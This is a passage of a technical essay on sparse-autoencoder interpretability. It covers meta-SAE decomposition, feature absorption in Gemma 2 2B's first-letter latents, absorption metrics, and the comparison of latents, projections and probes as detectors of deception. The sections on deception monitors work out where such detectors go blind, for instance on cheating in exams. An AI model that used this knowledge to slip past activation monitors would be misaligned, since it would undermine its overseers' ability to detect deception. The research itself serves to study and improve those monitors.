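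This is the only causal evidence in the meta-SAE work, and I don't think it's strong. The edit reduced the log-probability gap between "Japan" and "France" from 5.8 to 1.0, so the country nearly changed too. The model also still predicted "Japan" after the meta-latent for Japan was removed. In another edit, the meta-latent that moved Tokyo to France was one for the letters "-us", which the researchers themselves found unsatisfying. They found their edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents. Tokyo had four and Paris five, which allows up to 512 combinations, but there are only 16 ways for four attributes to change or stay the same, so some selective edits could turn up by luck. Running the same search with random directions would show how many.

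### What 55% can show

A score of 55% with four atoms is about ten times what random directions would reach if they were spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, and well above the one-third I estimated for directions confined to 100 dimensions. So the decoder directions of a large SAE share a lot of structure, and a dictionary with about one-twentieth as many atoms captures much of it. This is evidence against the idea that every latent is a separate, unrelated unit.

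The score is much weaker evidence of what the latents are made of, because different compositions would give similar scores. If every latent were a pure composite of seven equal atoms, a meta-SAE that used four of them would explain 57%. If every latent were absorbing and its own direction were missing from the dictionary, the meta-SAE would explain 50%. If the latents were finer features in families with a pairwise cosine of 0.55, one atom per latent would explain 55% with no composites. The score is also an average, so it could come from a mixture in which half the latents decompose perfectly and the other half hardly at all.

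The curve for each latent would be more informative than the average. For a finer feature in a single family, the fit improves a lot with the first atom and almost not at all afterwards, while for a composite it keeps improving until all the components are included. The Einstein latent's six meta-latents have similar strengths, which looks more like a combination than a single family. But Einstein could also have his own feature, with a direction close to those for scientists, celebrities and Germans because the model makes similar predictions about all of them.

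*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained meta-SAEs on a standard SAE and on a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries together so that the smaller ones must reconstruct the input on their own. With four active meta-latents, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance for the standard SAE and 42% for the Matryoshka SAE. The standard SAE's score also rose with dictionary size, while the Matryoshka SAE's stayed roughly level. Both SAEs were trained on the same model, so at least some of the shared structure comes from how the SAE is trained rather than from the model's features. Most of that structure remained in the Matryoshka SAE, though, and we don't know what score a dictionary of true features would get.

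### Would ideal latents decompose too?

One reader of the 2024 work suspected that even if an SAE had found the model's true features, someone could train a smaller, slightly lossy meta-SAE on them, as long as ignoring rare properties added little to its loss. One of the researchers replied that the latents of an idealised SAE would have no structure relating them for a meta-SAE to find. He wasn't sure that such an SAE was possible, or even desirable.

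If ideal latents were unrelated, the arithmetic supports the reply. A meta-SAE with 2,304 atoms could copy 2,304 of the 49,152 directions exactly, which would explain 4.7% of the variance. It could also explain about 5% of the variance in each remaining direction by chance. Training would improve on this somewhat, but I don't expect it to get near 55%.

But if Bricken and colleagues' conjecture is right, true features are related, and a meta-SAE would find that structure and explain a good part of it. The reply therefore works only if we define ideal features as unrelated, which is the point in dispute. *MetaSAEs* (2026), whose method penalises decomposable directions during training, warns that too strong a penalty forces directions apart even when their shared geometry reflects real structure in the data.

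A meta-SAE is itself an SAE and has the same weaknesses. Dorrell argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so its output reflects the method's assumptions as well as the network. The meta-SAE paper similarly concedes that meta-latents may themselves be common combinations of something simpler. A meta-SAE as large as the original SAE would learn the same latents again.

A good fit doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right atoms, even when they exist. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. Three of the four SAE types explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. In one such run, according to Shi and colleagues, only three of the 3,200 directions had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered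 nearly all the directions when every feature was equally common. But BatchTopK, the type Leask and colleagues used for their meta-SAE, was among the types that failed, so a meta-SAE of that type could explain 55% of the variance with the wrong atoms.

### Features of the activations or features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post written at Apollo Research, raises a more general objection. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe the statistical structure of a layer's output, from features of the model, which its later layers use in their computation. An SAE is trained only on the activations of one layer, so it may find features of the activations and miss features of the model.

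The simplest example in the post is a model that takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated. In the data, the pairs happen to lie on a complicated curve. Anyone who studies the activations will find the curve and may think it meaningful, although the model doesn't use it.

The post's version of the coloured-shapes example is closer to our problem. Suppose an SAE has learned the four combinations of two colours and two shapes. These four directions decompose into colours and shapes, but that doesn't tell us whether the model uses colour and shape separately. Its later layers might use the combinations because that makes some computation easier. In the comments, those defending the post added that the model's own representation need not be the sparsest one.

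Whatever its result, Heimersheim's test is limited because it checks whether simpler directions are enough to describe a latent, not how later layers respond to it. Even if "deception in exams" decomposes perfectly into deception and exams, later layers may still respond to the pair in a way that they don't respond to either part.

Several commenters thought the title went too far. One suggested intervening on a candidate feature and checking whether the model's output changes as expected. A reply said this gives some signal, but a direction close to a true feature would also pass. Another commenter argued that it doesn't matter much whether the model represents "red square" as one feature or "red" and "square" as two, because the effects of red squares and red circles together cover everything red. I find this fairly persuasive for building a detector. A monitor needs to detect whether deception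 is present, and both descriptions contain that information. The distinction matters more for deciding which latents to watch.

Other replies proposed using information about what the model does with its activations. The post's defenders accepted this and thought it conceded their point, since they had objected only to studying activations in isolation. They also agreed that their argument wasn't conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be".

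Some evidence suggests that activations contain structure the model doesn't need. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trained SAEs to preserve the model's later behaviour instead of its activations. These SAEs reproduced the direction of the activations much less accurately than ordinary SAEs that did similar damage to the model's predictions. However, the ordinary SAEs had far more latents active, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

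Shi and colleagues describe a method that decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations, applied to a small four-layer language model. When the method's developers varied the number of available components from half to four times the main setting, the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000. In the same comparison, dictionaries trained on activations used more latents when more were available. The developers credit a rule that any combination of components marked unimportant must be removable without harm, which exposes components that are too narrow. The rule held only partly, because a deliberate search found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically. If the result carries over to larger models, much feature splitting comes from describing only the activations.

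### A sharper test

We can learn more by testing what the unexplained part of a latent does than by measuring only the variance explained. The steps below use atoms from an ordinary SAE so that we can also check whether those atoms fired.

Fit the narrow latent's direction with a few atoms. Call the fitted part $\mathbf{s}$ and the remainder $\mathbf{r}$, so that $\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{r}$. Then collect passages on which the narrow latent fires, and note on each one whether the atoms' own latents fired. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $f$ is the narrow latent's strength and $F$ is the rest of the model, the effect of removing a part $\mathbf{v}$ is

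$$\Delta(\mathbf{v}) = F(\mathbf{x} - f\,\mathbf{v}) - F(\mathbf{x})$$

We measure this for $\mathbf{s}$, for $\mathbf{r}$, for both together, and for random directions as long as $\mathbf{r}$ with the covariance of typical activations.

| | Atoms' latents silent | Atoms' latents fire |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder does no more than a random direction | Composite that has silenced its parts | Composite direction, with the general detector still working |
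| Remainder has an effect of its own | Absorption, or a finer feature that has replaced the general latent | Finer feature alongside a working general latent |

The lower left cell needs one more comparison, between the effect of removing the deception atom on exam passages and its effect on other deceptive passages. If the output changes in the same way on both, the model is using one deception direction in both places, which favours absorption. If the output changes only on the other deceptive passages, the two directions were only close to each other.

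The comparison should be between directions on the same passages, not between latents. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together. They also study a causal measure that compares how the output changes when each latent's contribution is removed. If the rest of the model is linear, this measure can't exceed the overlap between the two latents' activations. In that case, a deception latent silenced by a composite would have no causal similarity to it, even if both add the same direction.

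Their analysis also shows that perpendicular directions can have the same effect on the output. A remainder could therefore be perpendicular to every atom and still have only effects that the atoms already have. So we have to look at which outputs $\Delta(\mathbf{r})$ changes, as well as how large it is.

The effects of the parts may not add up either. If $\Delta(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{r})$ differs a lot from $\Delta(\mathbf{s}) + \Delta(\mathbf{r})$, later layers are responding to the combination. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) offers a way to measure this by keeping or removing subsets of latents' contributions, holding everything else in the activation fixed, and checking whether the individual effects predict the joint one. For a pure composite, the same check on $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ would address the coloured-shapes objection by showing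 whether the model treats deception in exams as more than deception plus exams.

None of the meta-SAE experiments ran these steps together. The Tokyo edits changed meta-latents but not the remainder. Chanin and colleagues came closer when they ablated a latent for the word "short", but they started from a single known case.

A remainder that has its own effect could still be the exam direction, missing from the dictionary. To check, we can look at passages about honest exams and compare the remainders of many narrow latents. If the remainder of "deception in exams" also appears in latents for revision timetables and school admissions, it is probably an ordinary atom, and we should add it to the dictionary and rerun the fit.

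## Does the general latent fall silent in real language models?

To tell that a latent failed to fire, we have to know where it should have fired. For deception, someone would have to read every passage and judge whether it was deceptive, and readers would disagree. Chanin and colleagues therefore used the first letter of a word. Nobody disputes what that letter is, and a short program can label every token in the vocabulary with it.

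The task is less trivial for the model because it receives each token as a numbered vocabulary entry, not a string of letters. It has to learn that the token for "short" starts with S. Gemma 2 2B has mostly learned this, and it names the first letter about as reliably for long tokens as for short ones.

### First letters in Gemma 2 2B

Each prompt gives a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". Chanin and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the word "dog". They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the tokens and kept the rest for testing. They used SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind that covers every layer of the model.

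For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Usually one or two latents stood out clearly. They scored each by its F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

No SAE's latents scored as well as the probes. The first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall when few latents were active per token (low L0), and low precision and high recall when many were active. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, but the best L0 differed between letters. For rare letters such as Z, it was the lowest available.

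Low recall doesn't by itself mean absorption, so Chanin and colleagues looked closely at individual misses.

### The word "short"

In layer 3, latent 6510 of an SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59 appears to detect words starting with S. Its F1 is 0.81, so its recall could be anywhere from 68% to 100%, depending on its precision. In a sample prompt with many S words, it fired on all except "short". The first-letter information was still present, since the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could name its first letter.

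Another latent, number 1085, fired instead. It responds to variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT", and anyone reading its top examples would label it "the word short". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 (presumably compared with that latent's usual level on other S words), so it added about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction:

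$$5 \times 0.12 \approx 1 \times 0.6$$

To check whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero in turn and measured the change in a score. The score was the model's output for the correct letter minus its average output for the other 25. They also added back what the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that only the change to the latent could affect the result. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered the score by more than 6. No other latent had an effect close to 0.5.

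They then removed the S probe's direction from latent 1085's decoder direction and switched off what remained, which had almost no effect on the answer. So the "short" latent represents the letter S along the same direction that a probe learned from S words in general. This favours absorption over the idea that "short" represents its first letter in its own separate way. The remainder presumably matters for everything else about the word, which a spelling score can't measure.

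The S direction accounts for $0.12^2$, or 1.4%, of the squared length of latent 1085's direction. A sparse fit with an S atom would explain about one percentage point more variance than one without it, and a meta-SAE limited to four atoms would almost certainly use others. A latent can therefore silence a general detector while containing too little of the general direction for the decomposition tests described earlier to find it.

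This imbalance increases the L1 reduction from absorption. Suppose the S feature has strength 1 and everything specific to "short" has strength 8.3 in a perpendicular direction, which gives a cosine of 0.12. Two separate latents have an L1 of 9.3, while a single merged latent has an L1 of $\sqrt{8.3^2+1} \approx 8.36$. Merging therefore reduces L1 by 0.94, compared with 0.59 in the earlier example with two equal strengths. A weak general property can thus join a strong specific latent while raising its L1 by only about 0.06. The same calculation would apply to deception if it is weak compared with the subject of the passage.

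Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by turning off the latent for a word's real first letter and turning on the latent for another letter. This often worked in layers 7 to 9, but the averages obscured that the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. We would expect this if the letter latent carries the first letter for some words and more specific latents carry it for others, though other explanations are possible.

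### Capital L and lowercase l

The harmless split mentioned earlier comes from a layer 0 SAE, in which latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital L and latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l.

Chanin and colleagues detect this kind of split with a k-sparse probe, a linear probe restricted to the $k$ most useful latents. For the letter L, adding a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, a second latent made almost no difference.

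With "short", adding latent 1085 to latent 6510 would fix just one word and its variants. The next gap would need another latent.

### Counting absorptions

The absorption rate turns the "short" case into a count:

1. For one letter, find the main latents. Start with the single best latent, and add the next one for as long as doing so raises the F1 of the k-sparse probe by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the test tokens that the full linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random 200 and scale up.
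3. On each of these tokens, estimate the effect of removing each active latent on the model's answer, using a faster approximation to switching them off one at a time.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest harmful effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.
5. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly.

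Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 S tokens, the main latent misses 100 of them, and 40 of those misses pass the fourth step. The latent's recall on the 1,000 tokens is 90%, and the absorption rate is 4%. The other 60 misses may be absorption that the test is too strict to detect, or they may be unrelated to it.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at examples, and report that other values would work about as well: 0.01 to 0.05 for the F1 gain, anything up to 0.05 for the cosine and 0.5 to 3 for the gap. The cosine threshold is a weak test on its own. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so roughly one random direction in nine would pass. Most absorbing latents had cosines between 0.05 and 0.15. The classification depends mostly on the ablation gap, which in the "short" case was several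 times larger than required.

Every SAE they tested showed some absorption. These included hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, some with an L1 penalty and some with TopK. Wider SAEs absorbed more, and so did sparser ones. The absorption rate showed no obvious trend across layers but varied a lot between letters.

The increase with width fits the prediction that as more children get latents of their own, the parent's latent fails to fire on more of the cases it should cover. Training a larger dictionary to cover rarer concepts can therefore make the general detectors worse.

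The F1 threshold makes the distinction between harmless splitting and absorption depend partly on how many tokens a narrow latent covers, which I think matters. A narrow latent that would raise F1 by more than 0.03 becomes one of the main latents and counts as ordinary splitting, while one that would raise it by less can count as absorbing. For a letter with few words, even a fairly specific latent could raise F1 by enough to count as splitting.

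### Why the rate is probably too low

The count misses cases in which two or three latents share the S direction, because no single latent exceeds the others by enough to be counted. It also excludes partial absorption, because a main latent that fires at a fifth of its proper level isn't silent.

The count also fails after layer 17, because the model has by then copied the first letter from the word to the position where it will write its answer. Switching off a latent at the word no longer affects the answer, whether or not that latent had absorbed the letter. The metric therefore leaves out almost a third of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, though Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to continue there.

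The rate weights every vocabulary entry equally. But common words make up most of any real text, and the frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet suggested that they are more likely to have their own latents. A letter latent that misses 5% of the vocabulary could therefore miss a much larger share of the words in an ordinary passage.

### SAEBench's version

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite that covers over 200 SAEs, replaced the count with a measure that works at every layer. Chanin and Till both worked on it. It drops the ablation and asks how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the probe's direction, with length one. The main latents contribute $M$ and the absorbing latents contribute $A$:

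$$M = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}, \qquad A = \sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{A}{A+M}$$

The score is calculated only for tokens that the probe classifies correctly and on which $M$ is less than the projection of the model's own activation onto $\mathbf{p}$. Other correctly classified tokens score zero, and the final figure is the average over all correctly classified tokens. The "short" token would score close to 1. In the toy model with partial absorption, where the parent's latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1, the score would be about 0.78, while the original count would be zero.

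Karvonen and colleagues made the change after inspecting examples by hand. In some SAEs, most cases of absorption involved a weakened main latent, several absorbing latents, or both, and the original metric would have missed those cases.

The new version has the opposite weakness and can report absorption where there is none. In the published settings, any number of active latents can count as absorbing, as long as each has a positive overlap with the probe, however small. Suppose a main latent fires at 10 with a cosine of 0.6, so $M = 6$, and 50 unrelated latents also fire at 10 in random directions. Those with positive overlap contribute about 4 in total. The rest contribute about $-4$, which the score leaves out. If $M$ falls even slightly short of the model's projection, the score is about 40%, although no latent has absorbed anything. Real latents would rarely all be this strong, but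 some of the measured absorption could be this kind of interference. Raising the thresholds would reduce it.

On Gemma 2 2B, the trends match the original findings. Absorption got worse with width for nearly every type of SAE and improved as more latents were allowed to fire. It also got worse with width in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, on both the 2B and 9B models.

More recent figures on other models are high. Dalili and Mahdavi report a mean score of 66% for a published SAE on Mistral 7B. In 17% of cases they found full absorption, meaning that all the main latents fell below an activation threshold while another latent explained a substantial part of the letter. For three types of SAE on GPT-2 small, full absorption ranged from 21% to 35% at an L0 of 120.

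Some of these results conflict with the Gemma ones. For BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2, the mean score rose from 9% to 32% as L0 went from 60 to 240, the opposite of the Gemma trend. Accidental overlaps could contribute, because they become more common with more active latents and are larger in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, but they don't easily explain why full absorption also rose, from 15% to 28%. At an L0 of 60, full absorption (15%) was also higher than the mean score (9%), even though the formula should give a fully absorbed token a score close to 1, so the two figures probably don't count the same things.

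The ranking of SAE types isn't stable either. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs absorbed the least on Gemma 2 2B, and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also found less first-letter absorption in them than in other types. But on GPT-2 at an L0 of 120, Matryoshka SAEs absorbed the most. Karvonen and colleagues also saw different patterns on the small model Pythia 160M, and suggested that small models represent spelling less robustly.

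We don't know how noisy the absorption metric is. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six other SAEBench evaluations but left absorption out because it diagnoses one specific failure instead of measuring general quality. Most of the audited scores couldn't reliably separate similar SAEs. The audit used artificial activations with 128 known trees of parent and child features. These activations would also be good for testing the absorption metric, because the true parent is known on every input.

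### Is the probe the right standard?

Both versions treat a supervised probe as ground truth, but a probe for S might add up many word-specific directions, as the probe for "red" does in the coloured-shapes example. The random split between training and test tokens makes this easier, because "short" can be in one set and "Short" in the other.

The ablations partly address this worry for the original metric. Shi and colleagues grade evidence about features on a scale where a working probe supports only a claim near the bottom, and claims near the top need an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. The "short" experiment has both, but SAEBench's version of the metric lacks them, so its scores depend entirely on whether the probe found the right direction.

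*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measures absorption from labels and activations, without a probe. It treats a letter as the parent and a two-letter prefix, such as "st" within S, as the child. A latent counts as a child of the letter if at least half of the training tokens it fires on start with that letter. For one letter, absorption occurred on 35% of the tokens. Because the method uses no probe, these gaps don't depend on a badly trained one. However, labels show which letter a word starts with, but not whether the model represented that letter at the time.

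The same work found a different problem in SAEs with many active latents. At an L0 of 640, the best latent for a letter fired on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters, on average. Allowing more latents to fire may therefore remove the silences by making the detector respond to many other letters too.

### Why spelling may be unlike deception

The word "short" always starts with S, so the child feature ("short") never occurs without its parent ("starts with S"). This is the best case for absorption. Crib notes usually suggest cheating, but not always, since an honest student can hand them in or a teacher can confiscate them. Absorption was weaker in the toy model where the child sometimes occurred without its parent.

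Spelling is also a property of one token, and the latents that absorb it mostly respond to single words. Deception depends on context, can be partial and may only become clear several sentences later, so it isn't obvious which latents would absorb it or at which token the general latent would stop firing.

The first-letter experiments also don't test the original exam example, because deception and exams aren't a parent and child. We have seen a child's latent silence its parent's in a real model, but no experiment described here shows a composite of two independent features silencing both outside a toy model.

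Researchers have nevertheless continued to use spelling. *Tree SAE* (2026) again uses first letters and the 0.03 threshold, and accepts a latent as representing a letter if its F1 is above 0.4. A latent with perfect precision could pass with a recall just above 25%.

### Weekdays, countries and animals

The broadest test of meanings instead of letters comes from Dalili and Mahdavi. They measured absorption for ten families of words: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. The words came from natural text, so the contexts varied. These are their results for GPT-2 small, with about 24,600 latents and an L0 of 120:

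| SAE type | First letters, mean | First letters, full | Word families, mean | Word families, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 22% | 23% | 53% | 25% |
| BatchTopK | 25% | 21% | 55% | 30% |
| Matryoshka | 38% | 35% | 46% | 25% |

So absorption also occurs with features other than spelling. On average, latents other than the main ones supplied about half of what the SAE represented about the family, and the main latents were effectively silent in a quarter or more of cases. These figures are imprecise, since for TopK the mean score for word families had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across three training runs.

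Some of these cases may not be absorption. Some models represent days and months on circles, which may have no general "weekday" direction for the "Tuesday" latent to absorb. Dalili and Mahdavi attribute the results to multidimensional features. For countries and animals, a parent feature with many children seems a more natural explanation. Separate results for each family would help distinguish the two explanations, but the published figures average over all ten families.

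A related result is more encouraging for users who just want a detector. In another experiment, Dalili and Mahdavi looked for latents that fired on at least half of a family's examples with a precision of at least 20%. With about 12,300 latents, every SAE they tried had at least one such latent for each of the ten families, except BatchTopK at an L0 of 240, which had none for three families. General latents with large gaps therefore seem more common than general latents that have vanished, at least at this size.

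Even these families are lists of words, so a program can label "Tuesday" as a weekday almost as easily as it can label "short" as a word starting with S.

### Searching without a list of concepts

For most concepts we have neither labels nor a probe, so an automatic search would be useful. In absorption, the S latent and the "short" latent both give later layers the information that a word starts with S, but they never fire on the same token. We could therefore look for pairs of latents that never fire together but have similar effects when switched off.

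An attempt on Gemma 2 2B measured these effects on the latents of an SAE in a later layer, but it didn't work. Pairs that looked like absorption turned up both among those with very similar effects and among those with very different ones. Some of the pairs it flagged were unrelated, and others fired together once someone wrote a suitable prompt, even though the search had covered about a million prompts. Latents for single words were also a problem. For example, latents for "Barack" and "Obama" can't fire on the same token and may well have similar effects, but neither has absorbed the other.

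Dorrell checked only co-occurrence in GPT-2 small. In none of the 14 million pairs of latents did one fire only when the other did. Many words imply a more general one, as "labrador" implies "dog", so I would have expected a few such pairs if SAEs gave parent and child features separate, complete latents. This is indirect evidence that the gaps extend well beyond spelling, but it doesn't show which latents have them.

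Makelov and colleagues studied a task whose workings researchers had already mapped. GPT-2 small reads a sentence that mentions two people, one of whom gives something away, and has to name the recipient. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Makelov's team used this knowledge to build supervised dictionaries to compare with SAEs. Makelov and colleagues reported two failures. In occlusion, a property with slightly larger activations overshadows another property that the model uses, so the SAE fails to learn the overshadowed one. In over-splitting, the SAE breaks a simple yes-or-no property into many latents that are harder to interpret. Occlusion can make a detector fail even when no narrow latent has taken over the missing property.

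None of these experiments measures deception, and I know of none that does. A direct test would need deceptive and honest passages from many settings, including exams, and a general deception latent chosen without using the exam passages. We could then compare the latent's recall on exams with its recall elsewhere. For each miss, we would check whether another active latent supplied the deception direction and whether removing that direction changed the model's behaviour. Without these checks, the latent's silence on a passage about cheating might only mean that the model hadn't represented the cheating.

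## Does the atomic direction still detect the concept when its latent is silent?

The deception latent from the earlier example fires on 400 of 500 deceptive passages, a recall of 80%. The other 100 are about exams, and a composite latent fires on those instead. A researcher who tests the deception latent only on passages without exams will measure a recall of 100%. If 1% of the deceptive passages in the test set are about exams, recall is 99%, and ten misses in a thousand look like ordinary noise. To find the gap, the researcher has to calculate recall separately for passages about exams, which requires already suspecting that the latent misses them.

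This latent fires only on deceptive passages, but how much its silence lowers the chance of deception depends on the setting. Suppose one passage in ten is deceptive, both among passages about exams and among the rest. When the latent is silent, the chance of deception drops from 10% to about 2% for a randomly chosen passage, but stays at 10% for a passage about exams.

### Reading the direction directly

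The composite latent does not change the language model itself, so projecting the activation $\mathbf{x}$ onto the deception direction $\mathbf{d}$ gives 1 on all 500 passages, as in the earlier calculation. This assumes that nothing else in the activation overlaps with $\mathbf{d}$.

In a real activation, other features do overlap. Suppose 20 of them are active at strength 1, and each has a dot product of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ with $\mathbf{d}$, at random. The reading on a deceptive passage becomes

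$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d} = 1 + 0.1\,(s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_{20}), \qquad s_i = \pm 1$$

The errors partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$. Honest passages have the same noise around zero. If the noise is roughly bell-shaped, the detectors compare like this:

| Alarm rule | False alarms on honest passages | Caught outside exams (of 400) | Caught in exams (of 100) |
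|---|---|---|---|
| Deception latent fires | 0% | 400 | 0 |
| Projection above 0.5 | 13% | 347 | 87 |
| Projection above 1.04 | 1% | 186 | 46 |
| Latent fires, or projection above 1.04 | 1% | 400 | 46 |

So the direction still detects deception in exams. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches most cases but raises far too many false alarms for a setting where deception is rare. With false alarms held to 1%, it catches fewer deceptive passages overall than the latent does. Using both works better, since the latent is reliable outside exams and the projection onto the direction still works in them.

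The encoder can avoid much of this noise. Suppose the same 20 features $\mathbf{g}_i$ interfere every time and are at right angles to one another. An encoder with the direction

$$\mathbf{d} - \sum_{i=1}^{20} (\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{g}_i)\,\mathbf{g}_i$$

reads zero on each of them and $1 - 20 \times 0.01 = 0.8$ on deception. It gives up a fifth of the signal and removes all the noise. A real encoder can't do this for every feature, because at most 100 perpendicular directions can each overlap with $\mathbf{d}$ by 0.1. It can cancel common sources of interference and use its threshold against the rest.

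The encoder silences the deception latent in exams in the same way, by subtracting the exam direction. Using the decoder direction instead removes both subtractions, which restores the exam cases but also brings back the interference.

Averaging over a passage can reduce the noise, from 0.45 to 0.10 if different features interfere at each of 20 tokens. But features for the passage's subject stay active throughout, so averaging doesn't remove their interference.

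The direction may also be wrong. If a small SAE has mixed some of the exam direction into its deception latent, so that the decoder direction is proportional to $\mathbf{d} + 0.3\,\mathbf{e}$, an honest passage about exams scores 0.29 before any noise. And if the latent's label is wrong, its direction doesn't detect deception either.

### Latents in groups, and probes

Adding the composite latent to the detector also closes the gap. In the example, dividing the composite's activation by $\sqrt{2}$ and adding it to the deception latent's activation gives 1 on all 500 deceptive passages and 0 on honest ones. Sparse probing is an automatic search for such groups of latents. A common version ranks the latents by how much their average activation differs between deceptive and honest examples, keeps the top few and trains a classifier on them.

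The composite latent's average over the 500 deceptive passages is $0.2 \times 1.41 = 0.28$, so it should rank fairly high. If exams make up only 1% of the deceptive examples, the average is 0.014, and many irrelevant latents could rank above it. If the examples contain no exams, the average is zero, so sparse probing will leave the composite out and the group will have the same gap as the single latent.

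A linear probe works on the whole activation and can learn to cancel interference, as the encoder does. But it can also learn to miss cheating in exams. If the training examples include honest exams and deception in other settings, but no cheating in exams, then exams predict honesty, and the probe may give the exam direction a negative weight. On a passage about cheating in an exam, that negative contribution can cancel the positive one from the deception direction.

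| Detector | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Single latent | An SAE and a correct label for the latent | Stays silent where another latent takes over |
| Projection on the latent's decoder direction | The same, plus a threshold | Interference from other features, or a direction that mixes concepts |
| Group of latents from sparse probing | An SAE and labelled examples from every relevant setting | Omits narrow latents that rarely or never fired on the examples |
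| Linear probe | Labelled examples, but no SAE | Learns whatever separates the examples, which may not hold elsewhere |

### Other reasons for a silent latent

A latent labelled "deception" may fail to activate on a lie because another latent has absorbed its direction. The label may also be wrong, the SAE may never have learned the concept, or the model may not represent its own output as a lie.

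Three measurements help tell these apart: the projection of the activation onto the latent's decoder direction, the same projection of the SAE's reconstruction, and the score of a probe trained on labelled lies of the same kind. If another latent has taken over, both projections should be high. If the label is wrong, both should be low even though the probe works. If the SAE has missed the concept, the probe should work on the activation but lose accuracy on the reconstruction. If the probe also fails on the activation, the SAE may not be the cause.

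Chanin and colleagues showed that when a first-letter latent was silent, another latent supplied the missing direction. None of the studies below showed this for deception or harm, and none scored the projection onto a silent latent's decoder direction. They mostly compare single latents or groups of latents with linear probes.

### Living rooms in French

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison, using 113 yes-or-no tasks on Gemma 2 9B, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation at the last token differed most between positive and negative examples. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

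They imagined a practitioner who tries five standard probing methods on each task and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Then they added SAE probes to the options. The practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no consistent gain with little data, unbalanced classes or wrong training labels.

A lie may only become clear over several tokens, so a detector that reads only the last one could be at a disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried SAE probes that use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. These beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of 60 datasets, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that read only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information across tokens.

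These results partly fit absorption. SAEs that allowed more active latents gave better probes, and first-letter absorption on Gemma is also lower in such SAEs. But width made little difference to the probes, whereas absorption gets worse with width. A probe on 16 or more latents might hide that effect by including the latents that fire in place of the atomic one.

The clearest case of a silent latent comes from the task of detecting whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". One latent, which an automatic method labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, scored an AUROC of 0.99 on the English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations of them. The researchers had "living room" translated into 15 languages and found that the latent fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. Removing latents that looked irrelevant from the eight-latent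 probe for this task raised the probe's score on French by only 0.024, so misleading extra latents weren't the main problem.

A latent for French living rooms might have absorbed the general direction, but it's at least as likely that the silent latent only ever represented the English phrase and its label was too broad. Projecting the French activations onto the silent latent's decoder direction would distinguish these explanations. If the projections are high, the model uses that direction in both languages and the encoder fails to detect it.

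One result favours a latent over a probe. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. A latent trained without labels did considerably better on those sentences than a probe trained on the original labels, though the two were about equally accurate overall. Labels for deception would also contain mistakes, which a latent wouldn't learn because it is trained without labels.

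### Harmful requests behind jailbreaks

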